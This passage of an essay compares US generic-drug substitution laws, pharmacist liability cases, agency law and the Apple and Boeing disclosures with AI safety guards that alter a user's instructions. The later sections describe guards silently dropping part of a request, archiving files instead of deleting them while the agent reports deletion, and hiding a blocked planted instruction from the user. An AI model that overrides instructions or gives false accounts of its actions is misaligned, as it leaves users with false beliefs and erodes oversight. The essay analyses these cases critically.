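If patients often refuse, or pharmacists don't ask, a consent rule will reduce the use of cheaper drugs. Rome, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim (2022), in *State Laws and Generic Substitution in the Year After New Generic Competition*, measured the effect using insurance claims from 502,763 people who had started taking one of 34 drugs in the year after new generic competition began, in 2017 or 2018. In states that required consent or notification, 81.1% received a generic, compared with 82.9% elsewhere. After adjustment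 for differences between patients, the odds of getting a generic were 11% lower in the states with a requirement (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.91).

That comes to about 18 fewer people on a generic for every thousand who start a drug. Across a country this adds up to a lot of money, and the researchers recommend loosening the laws. But the effect on any one prescription is small. The study also groups consent with notification, so its results can't separate the effect of asking patients from the effect of telling them.

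We also can't tell from the claims why a patient ended up with the brand. Some pharmacists may have skipped the conversation because it takes time, which is clearly a loss. But some patients may have listened to the explanation and preferred the brand, in which case the lower figure partly reflects people using the choice the law gave them. Rome and colleagues consider the generics equally effective, so they count every missed substitution as a loss. Someone who thinks patients are entitled to an unwise preference would count fewer losses.

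An earlier study of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, found a much larger effect. *State Generic Substitution Laws Can Lower Drug Outlays Under Medicaid* (Shrank and colleagues, 2010) examined generic substitution after the cholesterol drug Zocor lost its patent in 2006. Substitution rates were 25% lower in states that required patient consent than in those that did not.

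Several differences between the studies probably contribute to the gap. The Medicaid study measured the effect of consent alone, which demands more of everyone than a notice does. It followed a single drug while its generic was new, and many of the patients were already used to the brand. The people in the later study were all starting a drug, so they had no familiar tablet to give up. Medicaid patients also pay little or nothing for either version, while many private insurance plans charge more for the brand, which gives patients a reason to accept the generic. The effect of asking for consent therefore seems to depend heavily on what people are used to and how much refusing would cost them.

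Rome and colleagues found no significant difference between states that require pharmacists to substitute generics and states that only allow it. This may be because pharmacies and insurers often have financial reasons to prefer generics anyway.

*Effects of generic substitution on refill adherence to statin therapy*, a nationwide study, followed new users of simvastatin (Zocor). More than nine in ten experienced a substitution, and they refilled their prescriptions more reliably than those who did not. This doesn't prove that substitution helps, since patients who keep refilling have more chances to experience one. Patients who actively declined a substitution refilled more reliably than those who accepted, perhaps because people who decline pay more attention to their treatment.

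### More doubt, more people to tell

The rules for ordinary generics depend on the products being nearly identical. When the match is weaker, or the consequences of a mismatch are worse, the law brings more people into the decision. Texas has rules for several such cases in one chapter:

| What the pharmacist does | The patient | The prescriber |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a brand with a generic | Chooses beforehand | Can forbid it; gets no separate notice |
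| Supplies a tablet instead of a capsule, or a liquid instead of a tablet | Must consent | Gets no separate notice |
| Refills certain sensitive drugs with another maker's version because the usual one is out of stock | Gets notice at the counter | Gets notice within 72 hours |
| Replaces a biologic with an interchangeable one | Chooses beforehand | Can forbid it; gets notice within three business days |
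| Gives an emergency refill that no doctor has authorised | Learns this at the counter | Gets notice as soon as reasonably possible |

Some drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, which means a small change in dose can make them toxic or ineffective. The state pharmacy board decides which drugs these are. A refill of one must normally be the same product from the same manufacturer as last time, unless the prescriber agrees otherwise. The rule is meant to keep patients on the product they already take, so it can prevent a switch between two generics as well as away from a brand.

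The medical need for the extra caution is disputed. *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics* describes case reports and observational studies in which equivalent versions of such drugs seemed to behave differently. Better-controlled studies found no evidence that switching made patients' illnesses worse. Texas kept the rule, which imposes only a modest burden because a pharmacist with the usual product in stock has nothing to report.

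In 2007 the state also drafted a stricter rule for drugs that prevent the rejection of a transplanted organ, which would have required a pharmacist to get the prescriber's permission before any swap. If the prescriber was unavailable or the usual product was out of stock, the pharmacist could have made the swap with the patient's consent, but would have had to notify the prescriber within 24 hours. The rule was to apply only if regulators had not settled the matter by July 2008. The draft shows that legislators wanted both the patient's consent and prompt notice to the doctor when a mistake could lead to the loss of a kidney.

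Texas relaxes its same-manufacturer rule for sensitive drugs when the prescribed drug is out of stock, but the replacement must still be generically equivalent. If no equivalent is in stock either, the substitution rules don't let the pharmacist choose a different drug that treats the same condition.

The emergency rule covers a patient who has run out of refills when the pharmacist can't reach the doctor. If stopping the drug might interrupt treatment or cause suffering, the pharmacist may supply up to 72 hours' worth, except for the most tightly controlled drugs. A separate rule for insulin allows up to 30 days' worth. German mandate law gives an agent similar freedom to act when delay is dangerous, but the Texas rule also limits how much the pharmacist can supply without authorisation, so that the supply lasts roughly until somebody with authority can take over.

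Hospital pharmacists routinely make substitutions that a retail pharmacy can't. The Orange Book doesn't compare different drugs for the same condition, such as morphine and meperidine for pain, but a hospital that stocks only one of several similar heartburn drugs may want its pharmacists to use that one whichever the doctor orders. In American hospitals, a committee of doctors and pharmacists typically approves a protocol that specifies which drug and dose will replace which, and the pharmacist applies it without calling the doctor. This practice is called therapeutic interchange.

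The hospital's doctors have consented in advance to substitutions, and they can usually insist on the original drug for a particular patient. Patients are seldom involved. The arrangement works fairly well because the doctors whose orders change have colleagues on the committee and see the patient again the next morning.

### Biologics and a list that keeps growing

Biologics are drugs derived from living organisms, such as insulin and antibodies. Other companies can't copy a biologic exactly, but they can make a highly similar version, called a biosimilar. Congress therefore created a further category, the interchangeable biosimilar. Under federal law, a pharmacist may substitute one "without the intervention of the health care provider" who wrote the prescription, as *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* explains. The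 law also doesn't require anyone to notify the doctor.

The states thought this too permissive and added their own duties. In New York, substitution of a cheaper interchangeable product is again mandatory, but the pharmacist must tell the prescriber the product's name and manufacturer within five business days. Texas allows three business days for this notice. *State Substitution Laws and Uptake of an Interchangeable Insulin Biosimilar* (Kwon, Sarpatwari and Dusetzina, 2025) analysed the laws of 48 states as of July 2021. Of these, 43 required notice to the patient, 23 required pharmacists to keep a record of the substitution, 21 required an explicit statement on the label, and only five required the prescriber's express approval.

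In both New York and Texas, a pharmacist can notify the prescriber of a substitution by entering it in an electronic record that the prescriber can open. Nobody has to check that the prescriber opens it, so a busy doctor may learn of the change only when a patient has a problem and the doctor looks for a cause. Both states also waive the notice when a refill is the same product as last time.

These duties appear to have a larger effect than the ones for ordinary generics. Kwon and colleagues studied 487,281 insulin prescriptions before and after November 2021, when the first interchangeable insulin went on sale. Its share rose from almost nothing to 15.7% in states with looser laws and to 8.9% in states with stricter ones. The adjusted difference was about 7 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12. There was no such difference for an insulin that pharmacists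 could not substitute, which makes it more likely that the laws caused it.

Of the separate duties, prompt notice to the doctor was most strongly associated with lower use, with a drop of about 8 points. Notice to the patient was associated with a drop of 3.5 points, but that estimate is compatible with no effect. The difference suggests that the paperwork of notifying doctors deters pharmacists more than a conversation about the substitution deters patients. The evidence is weak, though, because 43 of the 48 states required patient notice, which left few states for comparison. The researchers also saw only which product people received, not whether a pharmacist had made a substitution.

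The FDA has been making it easier for a biosimilar to qualify as interchangeable. Manufacturers used to run switching studies, in which patients alternated between the original drug and the biosimilar. GaBI Online's *Biosimilar interchangeability* reports that an FDA draft in June 2024 dropped the expectation of such studies. It lists 25 interchangeable products among the 97 biosimilars approved by June 2026. In October 2025 the agency proposed further cuts to clinical testing, and its commissioner said that "all biosimilars should be interchangeable", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's fast-evolving biosimilar and interchangeability frameworks*.

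The law firm Jones Day (2025) concluded that the drafts would effectively eliminate the distinction if the FDA finalised them. The agency released another revised draft on 9 March 2026 (Gomez, 2026, *PK Studies in the Crosshairs*). The changes were still drafts in late August, according to Schoenthaler's *FAQ* (2026). Abolishing the category altogether would take an act of Congress, and DIA Global Forum's *Special Section* notes that abolition is still a budget proposal.

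If the FDA goes ahead, pharmacists could soon substitute many more biologics without any state legislature voting on them, because state laws permit substitution of whatever is on the federal list. Anyone who gives standing consent to "approved substitutions" takes the same risk, since what counts as approved may expand after they agree. The duty to notify the prescriber becomes more useful as the list grows, because a substitution may not have been allowed when the doctor last checked the rules.

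The EU, by contrast, treats biosimilars as interchangeable by default, with no separate designation, but each member state decides whether a pharmacist may substitute one. Many national regulators have given little guidance. *Regulatory Information and Guidance on Biosimilars and Their Use Across Europe* found that only eight of 31 medicines agencies had an explicit position on interchangeability. European regulators can therefore accept that two products are equivalent without settling who may choose between them.

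### What an AI guard would need

A pharmacist who substitutes a drug holds a licence and works from a certified list of substitutes, and the prescriber can forbid the substitution. Today's AI guards have no equivalent of the licence or the list, and at best a version of the prescriber's veto.

The licence makes a named person responsible for the change, and that person can lose their livelihood over a bad one. No one is accountable in the same way for a revision by Tri-Guard or Claude Code's classifier. Their developers have published error rates, which most pharmacists don't do. Those rates help users decide whether to trust a guard in general, but they don't show who is responsible for a particular altered task. Courts have had to settle the equivalent question for pharmacists and drug makers.

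A bigger problem is that an AI guard has no equivalent of the FDA's list. The FDA compares products before anyone prescribes them, has nothing to gain from a particular sale, and can suspend its judgement when new evidence raises doubts. A guard judges equivalence in the middle of a task, from a short description of what the user seems to want. This is like substituting Adalat CC for Procardia XL because both contain extended-release nifedipine, even though the FDA does not rate them as equivalent to each other.

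Some software changes could probably go on a certified list. If a task only reads data, an agent with read-only access should return the same answer as one with full access, and an independent tester could verify this for each tool. Archiving a backup instead of deleting it could not go on the list, because some users want the data destroyed. Dropping half of a user's message, as Tri-Guard did in the wind-tunnel case, resembles filling one of two prescriptions and returning the other without mentioning it. Passing a request to a different model is closer to therapeutic interchange, for which even hospitals want a protocol that the doctors have accepted.

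TRIAD gives the user no veto, and in Claude Code a user's "don't push" can lapse during a long conversation. "Dispense as written", by contrast, stays on the prescription as long as the prescription exists. A designer could copy this by attaching the user's prohibition to the task itself, so that every later step would have to include it.

A guard can disclose a change more easily than a pharmacist can. A pharmacist may have to inform both the doctor who gave the order and the patient who will take the drug, and may have to spend several minutes on a conversation or a fax. The user of an AI agent often fills both roles, so one message can serve as both the label and the notice to the prescriber, and sending it takes almost no effort. The drop in generic use under consent and notice rules is therefore a poor guide to how much of a burden notice from a guard would be. It may be a better guide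 to the burden of asking for consent, because a question interrupts a user much as it does a patient at the counter.

Guards compare least favourably with pharmacists in their reason for changing an instruction. A guard that rewrites an unsafe plan without asking does something that substitution laws don't authorise even a licensed pharmacist to do. These laws let a pharmacist replace a drug with a cheaper one that should have the same effect, but not choose a safer drug because the prescribed one seems dangerous and send the patient home with it. A Texas pharmacist must use professional judgement to decide whether a prescription is valid, and must refuse to fill one that isn't. A pharmacist who suspects that a valid order contains a dangerous mistake would ordinarily phone the doctor.

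## Court cases on pharmacists who changed, or failed to question, a prescription

Some patients have sued pharmacists for supplying a different drug from the one the doctor ordered, and others for filling a dangerous order without questioning it. An AI guard that spots a dangerous instruction must also choose whether to obey, object or supply something else. In the four main cases below, the judges ruled before any trial on whether a pharmacist could be liable at all, and left it to a jury to decide whether the pharmacist being sued was liable.

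### Supplying the wrong drug

By August 1964, John and Dorothy Troppi had seven children and, after a miscarriage, did not want more. Their doctor phoned in a prescription for Norinyl, an oral contraceptive, to a pharmacist, Frank Scarf. According to the couple's complaint, Scarf negligently supplied Nardil instead, which the court describes as a mild tranquilliser. Mrs Troppi took it every day, believing it was the contraceptive. She became pregnant in December and had a healthy son the following August.

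In *Troppi v. Scarf* (1971), the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed a trial judge who had dismissed a couple's lawsuit on the ground that a healthy child was worth more to them than anything they had lost. The court held that a pharmacist who negligently supplies a drug other than the one requested is liable for the resulting harm. The rule dates back to at least 1882, when the state's supreme court allowed a claim by a customer who asked for Epsom salts, received zinc sulphate and suffered severe burns. The California Court of Appeal's *Stills v. Gratton* (1976) summarises the Michigan ruling as leaving damages to be assessed as in any other negligence case.

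Scarf gave Mrs Troppi a tranquilliser by mistake, so the case doesn't settle what happens after a deliberate, well-meant swap. But if he had turned her away, she would have known she had no contraceptive and could have gone to another pharmacy. Instead she relied on the wrong pills, as the user in the backup example relies on a deletion that never happened.

In *Hoar v. Rasmusen*, a 1938 Wisconsin case, a druggist misfilled a prescription and later misinformed the doctor about the ingredients. Further applications of the preparation, made in reliance on that statement, caused a more serious injury. *Negligence* (1939), a note in the Michigan Law Review, reports that the court held either act to be an actionable misrepresentation. By that reasoning, if a guard moved files and the agent reported that it had deleted them, the false report would be a separate problem from the move.

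### When the pharmacist should have stopped

Patrick McLaughlin, a lumberjack with a back injury, became addicted to the painkiller propoxyphene. In 1988, he received 1,072 tablets through 24 refills. They should have lasted 188 days, but he took them in 62. One Hooks drugstore in South Bend, Indiana, filled most of his prescriptions. His doctor eventually noticed and stopped prescribing. Soon afterwards, McLaughlin's wife found him holding a shotgun to his head, though he did not fire. The couple sued the pharmacy for continuing to fill the prescriptions.

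In *Hooks SuperX, Inc. v. McLaughlin* (1994), a majority of the Indiana Supreme Court held that when a customer refills a dangerous drug unreasonably fast, the pharmacist must "cease refilling the prescription pending direct and explicit directions from the prescribing physician". A lower appeals court had found that the pharmacy had no duty to stop refilling, because such a duty would undermine the relationship between doctor and patient.

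The court reasoned that customers rely on a pharmacist's expertise, that addiction was a foreseeable result of so many tablets, and that the state had a strong interest in preventing drug abuse. It doubted that the duty would set pharmacists against doctors, since Indiana law already protected a pharmacist who refused in good faith to fill a harmful prescription. The duty would also put little burden on Hooks, because its computers already showed pharmacists a customer's history at that store.

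The ruling doesn't make every early refill a breach. A patient may need extra tablets just after surgery or before a journey, so the test is what an ordinarily prudent pharmacist would do in the circumstances. Under this ruling, the pharmacist holds the order unchanged until the doctor answers, rather than reducing the dose to a safer one.

An Indiana appeals court later applied similar reasoning to a customer for whom the drug OsmoPrep was allegedly risky. Her family pointed to her age, the amount prescribed and her prescription history, according to an extract published by Indiana Courts (2011). The judges held that this information gave the pharmacist a duty to exercise professional judgement (The Indiana Lawyer, *Appeals court reverses summary judgment for pharmacist, CVS*).

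### Warning about a known allergy

On 4 August 1993, Heidi Happel phoned her doctor about severe menstrual cramps, and he prescribed the painkiller Toradol. He knew that she was allergic to aspirin but did not know that people with this allergy must not take Toradol.

The Wal-Mart pharmacy that filled the prescription had both pieces of information. Its staff had asked about Happel's allergies on each of about six earlier visits, and they asked her husband again when he collected the drug. The pharmacy's manager testified that the pharmacist would have had to override a computer warning to fill the order. Happel had trouble breathing within forty minutes of the first dose. She phoned the pharmacy, where someone told her there should be no problem, and she later went into anaphylactic shock.

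In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy must warn either the doctor or the patient when it knows of the patient's allergy and knows that the allergy rules out the drug. The burden was "extremely small", since one phone call would have been enough.

Wal-Mart objected that a duty based on what a pharmacy knows would give pharmacies a reason to stop asking about allergies. The court replied that the only possible reason to ask was to keep customers from getting a drug they are allergic to. Customers who answer therefore rely on the pharmacy to act on what they say. The same argument could apply to an operator that tells users a guard checks every action, because those users may reasonably check less themselves.

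### Courts that leave the matter to the doctor

Wal-Mart's main defence was the learned intermediary doctrine, which requires the maker of a prescription drug to warn only the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. The doctor is the "learned intermediary" because, unlike the manufacturer, the doctor knows the patient as well as the drug.

Courts in several states have extended the doctrine to pharmacists. The Illinois Supreme Court recounts that lower courts in the state had found that pharmacists had no duty to pass on a manufacturer's warning about stomach bleeding, or to warn that a doctor had prescribed an excessive quantity. The right quantity can vary between patients, and one of these courts said that a pharmacist who had to judge it would have to "practice medicine without a license". Happel's case was different because nobody needed medical judgement to see that she should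 not have the drug.

In *Morgan v. Wal-Mart* (2000), a boy died after taking desipramine, and a jury found the pharmacy negligent for not warning of the drug's dangers. The Texas Court of Appeals reversed the verdict. It held that pharmacists have no general duty to warn of possible adverse reactions, but left open whether they could be liable in special circumstances, such as a known contraindication (a condition that rules out the drug).

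Courts also disagree about how much a pharmacist must do with information already on file. HarrisMartin's *Pharmacies Not Liable for Failure to Warn Patient of Excessive Quantities* (2016) reports an Illinois case about Gilbert Hernandez, whose family blamed his death on an excessive methadone prescription. Two pharmacies had access to his prescription history, but the court held that the state's drug law did not require them to monitor it. An Indiana court had treated access to such a history as a reason to impose a duty. The National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn* describes another Illinois decision, in which the judges refused to distinguish between too high a dose and a normal dose taken for too long.

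A pharmacist who notices that a prescription is unusual has enough reason to phone the doctor, even though the Illinois judges are right that pharmacists often can't tell whether such a prescription is a mistake. The doctor still makes the medical decision. The worry about practising medicine is therefore a strong objection to changing the dose, a somewhat weaker one to alarming the patient, and a very weak one to asking the doctor.

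### Telling the doctor as well as the patient

Yarushka Rivera had epilepsy and took Topamax to prevent seizures. When she turned nineteen in August 2009, her insurer, MassHealth, began to require a form from her doctor before it would pay. The insurer told only the pharmacy. Rivera's family could not afford the $399.99 price and tried repeatedly to get the prescription filled at Walgreens. They say the pharmacists kept promising to contact the doctor, but his office says nobody did. The form would have taken the doctor ten minutes or less. Rivera died after a seizure that October.

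In *Correa v. Schoeck* (2018), a majority of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Walgreens had to take reasonable steps to notify both the patient, Rivera, and her doctor each time she tried to fill the prescription. Walgreens had argued that telling the patient was enough. But an expert for Rivera's mother said that doctors respond better to a pharmacy's request than to a patient's, partly because the pharmacy knows which form the doctor needs and partly because doctors may attribute a patient's urgency to anxiety. Walgreens pharmacists could also fax the doctor with one click.

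The court limited the duty, so Walgreens did not have to check that the doctor had received the message or keep asking until he acted. The majority wrote that a pharmacy can protect itself by notifying both the patient and the doctor and "making a contemporaneous record of having done so". Walgreens did not routinely keep such records at the time, so the court could not use them to tell whether anyone had contacted the doctor.

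Justice Lowy agreed that pharmacies must tell the patient, but disagreed that they must also tell the doctor. He feared that patients would follow up with their doctors less if they thought the pharmacy was doing it, and that a single fax or voicemail might achieve nothing. He also asked whether the most conscientious pharmacies would expose themselves to greater liability when their efforts failed. His first worry fits the facts fairly well, since Rivera's family say they relied on promises that Walgreens would contact the doctor. It is also a reason to tell patients exactly what the pharmacy has done, so that they know what they still need to do.

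The Massachusetts judges described their decision as part of what Nevada's highest court had called a "modern trend". Under that approach, the learned intermediary doctrine does not protect a pharmacist who knows of a risk to a particular customer. The pharmacist must warn the customer or notify the doctor.

### Whether a pharmacist may fix the order

These opinions require the pharmacist to hold the order or notify somebody. None of them endorses replacing the prescribed drug with a safer one.

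The nearest thing to permission to change a prescription is in a Washington case quoted by the Illinois judges, *McKee v. American Home Products* (1989), which describes a duty to look out for obvious errors in a prescription and "to take corrective measures". A Massachusetts regulation quoted in *Correa* similarly requires "appropriate measures to ensure the proper care of the patient". The regulation's examples are consulting the doctor and consulting the patient, and the Illinois court cites *McKee* to support a duty to warn, though either phrase could cover a change of drug if read alone.

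Nobody in these lawsuits argued that the pharmacist should have changed the drug, so the courts did not need to decide whether to forbid it. Still, a pharmacist who changed a drug would be taking a considerable risk. Suppose the Wal-Mart pharmacist had noticed Happel's allergy and quietly supplied another painkiller. Her doctor would have gone on believing that she was taking Toradol. Two of the most obvious replacements, ibuprofen and acetaminophen, would also have been dangerous, because Happel was allergic to them too. If the pharmacist had chosen badly, the pharmacist would probably have been liable under the rule in *Troppi*.

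### How a generic can cost a patient a lawsuit

Two US Supreme Court decisions, issued two years apart, show that even a lawful substitution of a medically equivalent drug can leave the patient worse off in court.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, a brand-name drug for nausea, directly into her vein. Some of it entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned about the drug entering an artery, but not specifically about injecting it directly into a vein, which is riskier than using a drip. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for her settlement with the clinic.

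The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that federal law overrode Levine's state-law claim because the FDA had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). An FDA regulation lets a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both state and federal law.

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had prescriptions for Reglan, a brand-name stomach drug, but their pharmacists gave them the generic, metoclopramide. Both took it for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. Studies have found the condition in up to 29% of patients who take the drug for that long. The women sued the generic manufacturers for failing to warn them adequately.

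In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against patients who had sued generic drug manufacturers over inadequate warnings. Federal law requires a generic's label to match the brand's, and the FDA interpreted its rules as barring generic manufacturers from strengthening a warning on their own. State law required a safer label, so the manufacturers could not comply with both, and federal law prevailed. The manufacturers could have asked the FDA to seek a change to the brand's label, but Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that this did not save the patients' claims because the question was what a manufacturer could do independently.

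The majority conceded that the result "makes little sense" from the two women's point of view, because *Levine* would have protected their claims if they had taken Reglan itself. But Thomas wrote that the Court's task was not to judge whether Congress's scheme was strange, and that the special rules for generics had brought cheaper drugs to the public more quickly. Congress and the FDA could change the rules.

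Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the manufacturers had not tried to get a better label. She would have required them to prove that the FDA would have refused one. She wrote that the majority's rule made a patient's right to compensation depend on the "happenstance" of which version the pharmacist supplied. Generics made up 75% of prescriptions dispensed, and many patients had no real choice of version. She also warned that the ruling might lead states to reconsider their substitution laws.

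The Court later extended the rule to claims that a generic drug's design was defective. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules generic drug design defect claims preempted by federal law* (2013) reports that the majority rejected the argument that a manufacturer could comply with both federal and state law by no longer selling the drug.

Under New York's mandatory substitution law, then, a patient's right to sue over a poor warning can depend on whether the doctor wrote "dispense as written". The FDA's equivalence codes don't reflect that difference. Similarly, when a system falls back from one AI model to another, the replacement might do the task equally well but come from a company with different terms on liability or data. A notice that mentioned only the quality of the answer would leave out the change in terms.

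### The general duties of an agent

The pharmacy cases concern negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Agency law deals more directly with people who act on someone else's instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes the American rules and is influential, though it is not legislation.

Under section 2.02, an agent's authority covers what the principal's instructions imply as well as what they state. Open Casebook gives the example of a person asked to repair some brakes. That person doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but has no authority to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

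Section 8.09 requires the agent to stay within that authority and comply with all the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.11 adds a duty to inform, which LawShelf's *Business Law the Principal Agent Relationship* describes as a duty to make a reasonable attempt to give the principal relevant facts.

In the backup example, the user says they want to free disk space. The agent can use that purpose to fill gaps, such as which tool to use, but it is a much weaker reason to archive the files when the user said to delete them. Whatever the agent does, the user would want to know where the files are now.

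Under the American Law Institute's section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances change and the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the agent discovers that the live database is corrupt and the old backups are the only good copies, its authority to delete them has probably ended. This justifies stopping, but it doesn't by itself authorise the agent to do something else with the files.

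Section 8.06 sets conditions for consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as using the principal's property for the agent's own purposes. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the material facts, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't wish to know them. The consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The section is a good model for case consent and standing consent to alterations, though it does not deal with disobedience as such. A statement like "We may modify your requests for safety" would probably not meet its conditions, because it barely specifies a type of act.

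An agent that acts for two principals in a transaction between them must tell each of them so. The reason for this rule also applies to a guard that an employer installs on an employee's coding agent, though the two cases don't match exactly. The employee will read the agent's report differently after learning that the guard also follows the employer's instructions.

### Whether AI systems can owe these duties

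The Restatement defines agency as a relationship that two persons both agree to. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the Restatement's commentary rules out a computer program as either principal or agent, though some scholars disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models because they cannot consent. It concedes that the arrangement can closely resemble agency when an organisation configures a system, gives it credentials and presents it to the public.

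A duty of obedience also does little for the user when nobody can enforce it against the AI system. A principal can sue a disloyal human agent, but *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system is property under current law, with no duties and no direct liability. The paper argues that agency without personhood breaks core legal doctrines.

Other scholars still think the rules are useful. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that agency law has long handled a problem AI developers now face, which is that nobody can spell out every wish in advance. Implied authority lets the agent fill the gaps, and the duty of loyalty requires it to fill them for the principal's benefit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that the law protects third parties who deal with an agent, as well as the principal.

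Kolt uses agency law to identify problems such as hidden information and excessive discretion, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work for AI systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews two proposals to change the law. One would recognise programs as agents, and the other would treat AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties without being legal persons. Under the second proposal, an AI agent would refuse illegal actions even when its principal ordered them, but the proposal as described does not give it authority to substitute a lawful instruction. The review objects that this literature depends heavily on common law and neglects other legal systems. This neglect matters for altered instructions because the German rule on mandates is clearer than the Restatement about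 when an agent must give notice and wait.

*Acting with AI* (2026) instead puts the duty on the developer. It proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which courts would examine how a system is built. The system should ask for confirmation before large financial commitments, irreversible changes, harm to third parties or the publication of factual claims. Long-running agents would also need logs showing where they departed from what the user delegated. The paper argues that judges and juries can assess such features more easily than whether a model's output was reasonable.

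This standard would probably catch the original command to delete the backups, because deletion is irreversible, but it might miss the guard's alteration. Moving files to an archive is reversible and costs little, so it could trigger none of the listed checkpoints and still leave the user with a false belief. A standard meant to cover guards would also need a trigger for any action that differs from the instruction.

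*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing, in which the company tells investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions would legally bind the user or the business deploying it. The paper also reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts.

A court could decide many cases about guards without settling whether software can be an agent. In *Happel* and *Correa*, computer systems supplied the information or raised the alert, and the courts held that Wal-Mart and Walgreens had a duty to pass it on. A user could similarly argue that an operator whose guard detects a danger has a duty to tell the user. The argument would be easier to make where the danger is physical, as it was for both patients, than where the user has lost only money or data.

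## Products that hid a protective change: slowed iPhones and the Boeing 737 MAX

Apple and Boeing sold products whose software overrode users' commands to prevent something worse, and neither company told users that this could happen. Apple's software slowed ageing iPhones to stop them switching off without warning. Boeing's software pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. Some iPhone owners probably bought new phones they didn't need, and two MAX crashes killed 346 people. Unlike a pharmacist, who changes one prescription at a time, these companies built the change into every unit, so regulators and prosecutors looked mainly at what the companies had told people.

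### Why Apple slowed ageing iPhones

A lithium-ion battery gets worse at supplying sudden bursts of current as it ages, and cold or a low charge has the same effect. Gray (2017), in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone*, quotes the statement in which Apple first explained this to the public. The cause is the battery's internal resistance, which rises with age. Under load, the voltage that reaches the phone is roughly

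$$V = V_0 - IR,$$

where $V_0$ is the battery's voltage at rest, $I$ is the current the phone draws and $R$ is the internal resistance.

Suppose, for illustration, that a phone needs at least 3.2 volts and its battery supplies 3.7 volts at rest. If the battery's resistance is 0.1 ohms, a 3-amp burst lowers the voltage to 3.4 and the phone stays on. If aging has raised the resistance to 0.2 ohms, the same burst lowers the voltage to 3.1 and the phone switches off, even if the screen showed plenty of charge. Software that limits the burst to 2 amps keeps the aged battery at 3.3 volts, so the phone stays on, but the processor does its heaviest work more slowly.

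Apple began limiting processor speed on some iPhones with iOS 10.2.1 in January 2017 and extended the limit to the iPhone 7 with iOS 11.2 that December. In February 2017 the company announced that the first update had cut unexpected shutdowns on the iPhone 6s by more than 80%, but did not mention that it slowed the processor.

Users discovered the slowing themselves. In December a Reddit user reported that his iPhone scored far better on a speed test after he replaced the battery. John Poole, whose company makes the Geekbench speed test, then compared scores from many phones and found clusters of unusually low scores that had appeared after the update. Apple confirmed the slowing on 20 December. Rumours that the company deliberately slowed old phones had circulated for years on Apple enthusiast websites, as *Apple apologizes for slowing iPhones, offers discounted batteries* (2017) notes,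 so the admission looked like proof.

A week later, Apple's *A Message to Our Customers about iPhone Batteries and Performance* (2017) apologised for how the company had communicated and denied that Apple would ever "degrade the user experience to drive customer upgrades". MacStories' *Apple Apologizes for Poor Communication About iPhone Throttling* reports that Apple also cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 until the end of 2018 and promised an update that would show owners their battery's condition.

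The update, iOS 11.3, arrived in March 2018 and also included an off switch. From then on, the affected models slowed down only after an unexpected shutdown. A message in the battery settings explained that the phone had shut down because the battery could not supply enough power, that the phone was now limiting performance, and that the owner could disable the limit. Another unexpected shutdown restored the limit, which the owner could disable again. Apple kept the protective change but now explained it and let owners refuse it. However, owners had to open the battery settings to find the explanation.

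### What Apple paid, and on what grounds

In February 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France after a complaint from the association Halt Planned Obsolescence. *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (Burnett, 2020) cites a French newspaper's report that this was the consumer authority's largest fine for fraud. The legal ground was a "misleading commercial practice by omission". Apple had not told owners that installing iOS 10.2.1 or 11.2 was likely to slow their phones (PYMNTS).

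The authority had passed its findings to the Paris prosecutor, who approved a settlement. Apple accepted it and had to publish a notice on its website for a month, according to iClarified. Because of the settlement, no French court ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

The authority also noted that owners could not return to the earlier version of iOS, and that many may have replaced a battery or a whole phone as a result. A warning would therefore have been most useful before installation, when owners could still decline the update. A later warning would have explained the slowing, but owners could have reversed it only by buying a new battery.

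In the United States, Apple agreed in March 2020 to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action by iPhone owners, but denied wrongdoing. Payments began in January 2024. In a separate settlement in November 2020, Apple agreed to pay $113 million to 33 states and the District of Columbia, according to *Apple to pay $113 million to settle claims over iPhone ‘batterygate’* (Dolmetsch, 2020). California received $24.6 million of this. Apple again admitted no wrongdoing, but it had to give customers truthful information about battery health, performance and power management (Android Authority, 2020).

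The states' complaint went further than the French one. According to *AG Slatery Announces $113 Million Settlement with Apple over iPhone Throttling* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2020), the attorneys general alleged that Apple had discovered a battery problem and concealed it instead of disclosing it or replacing the batteries. On this account, the update was part of the concealment. An owner whose phone kept switching off would take it to a repair shop, where a technician would probably find the weak battery. If the phone only became slow, the owner would think it was old and start looking at new models.

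A guard can hide a problem in the same way. For example, TRIAD may do this when it steers an agent away from a planted instruction and doesn't tell the user.

### How MCAS moved the nose of the 737 MAX

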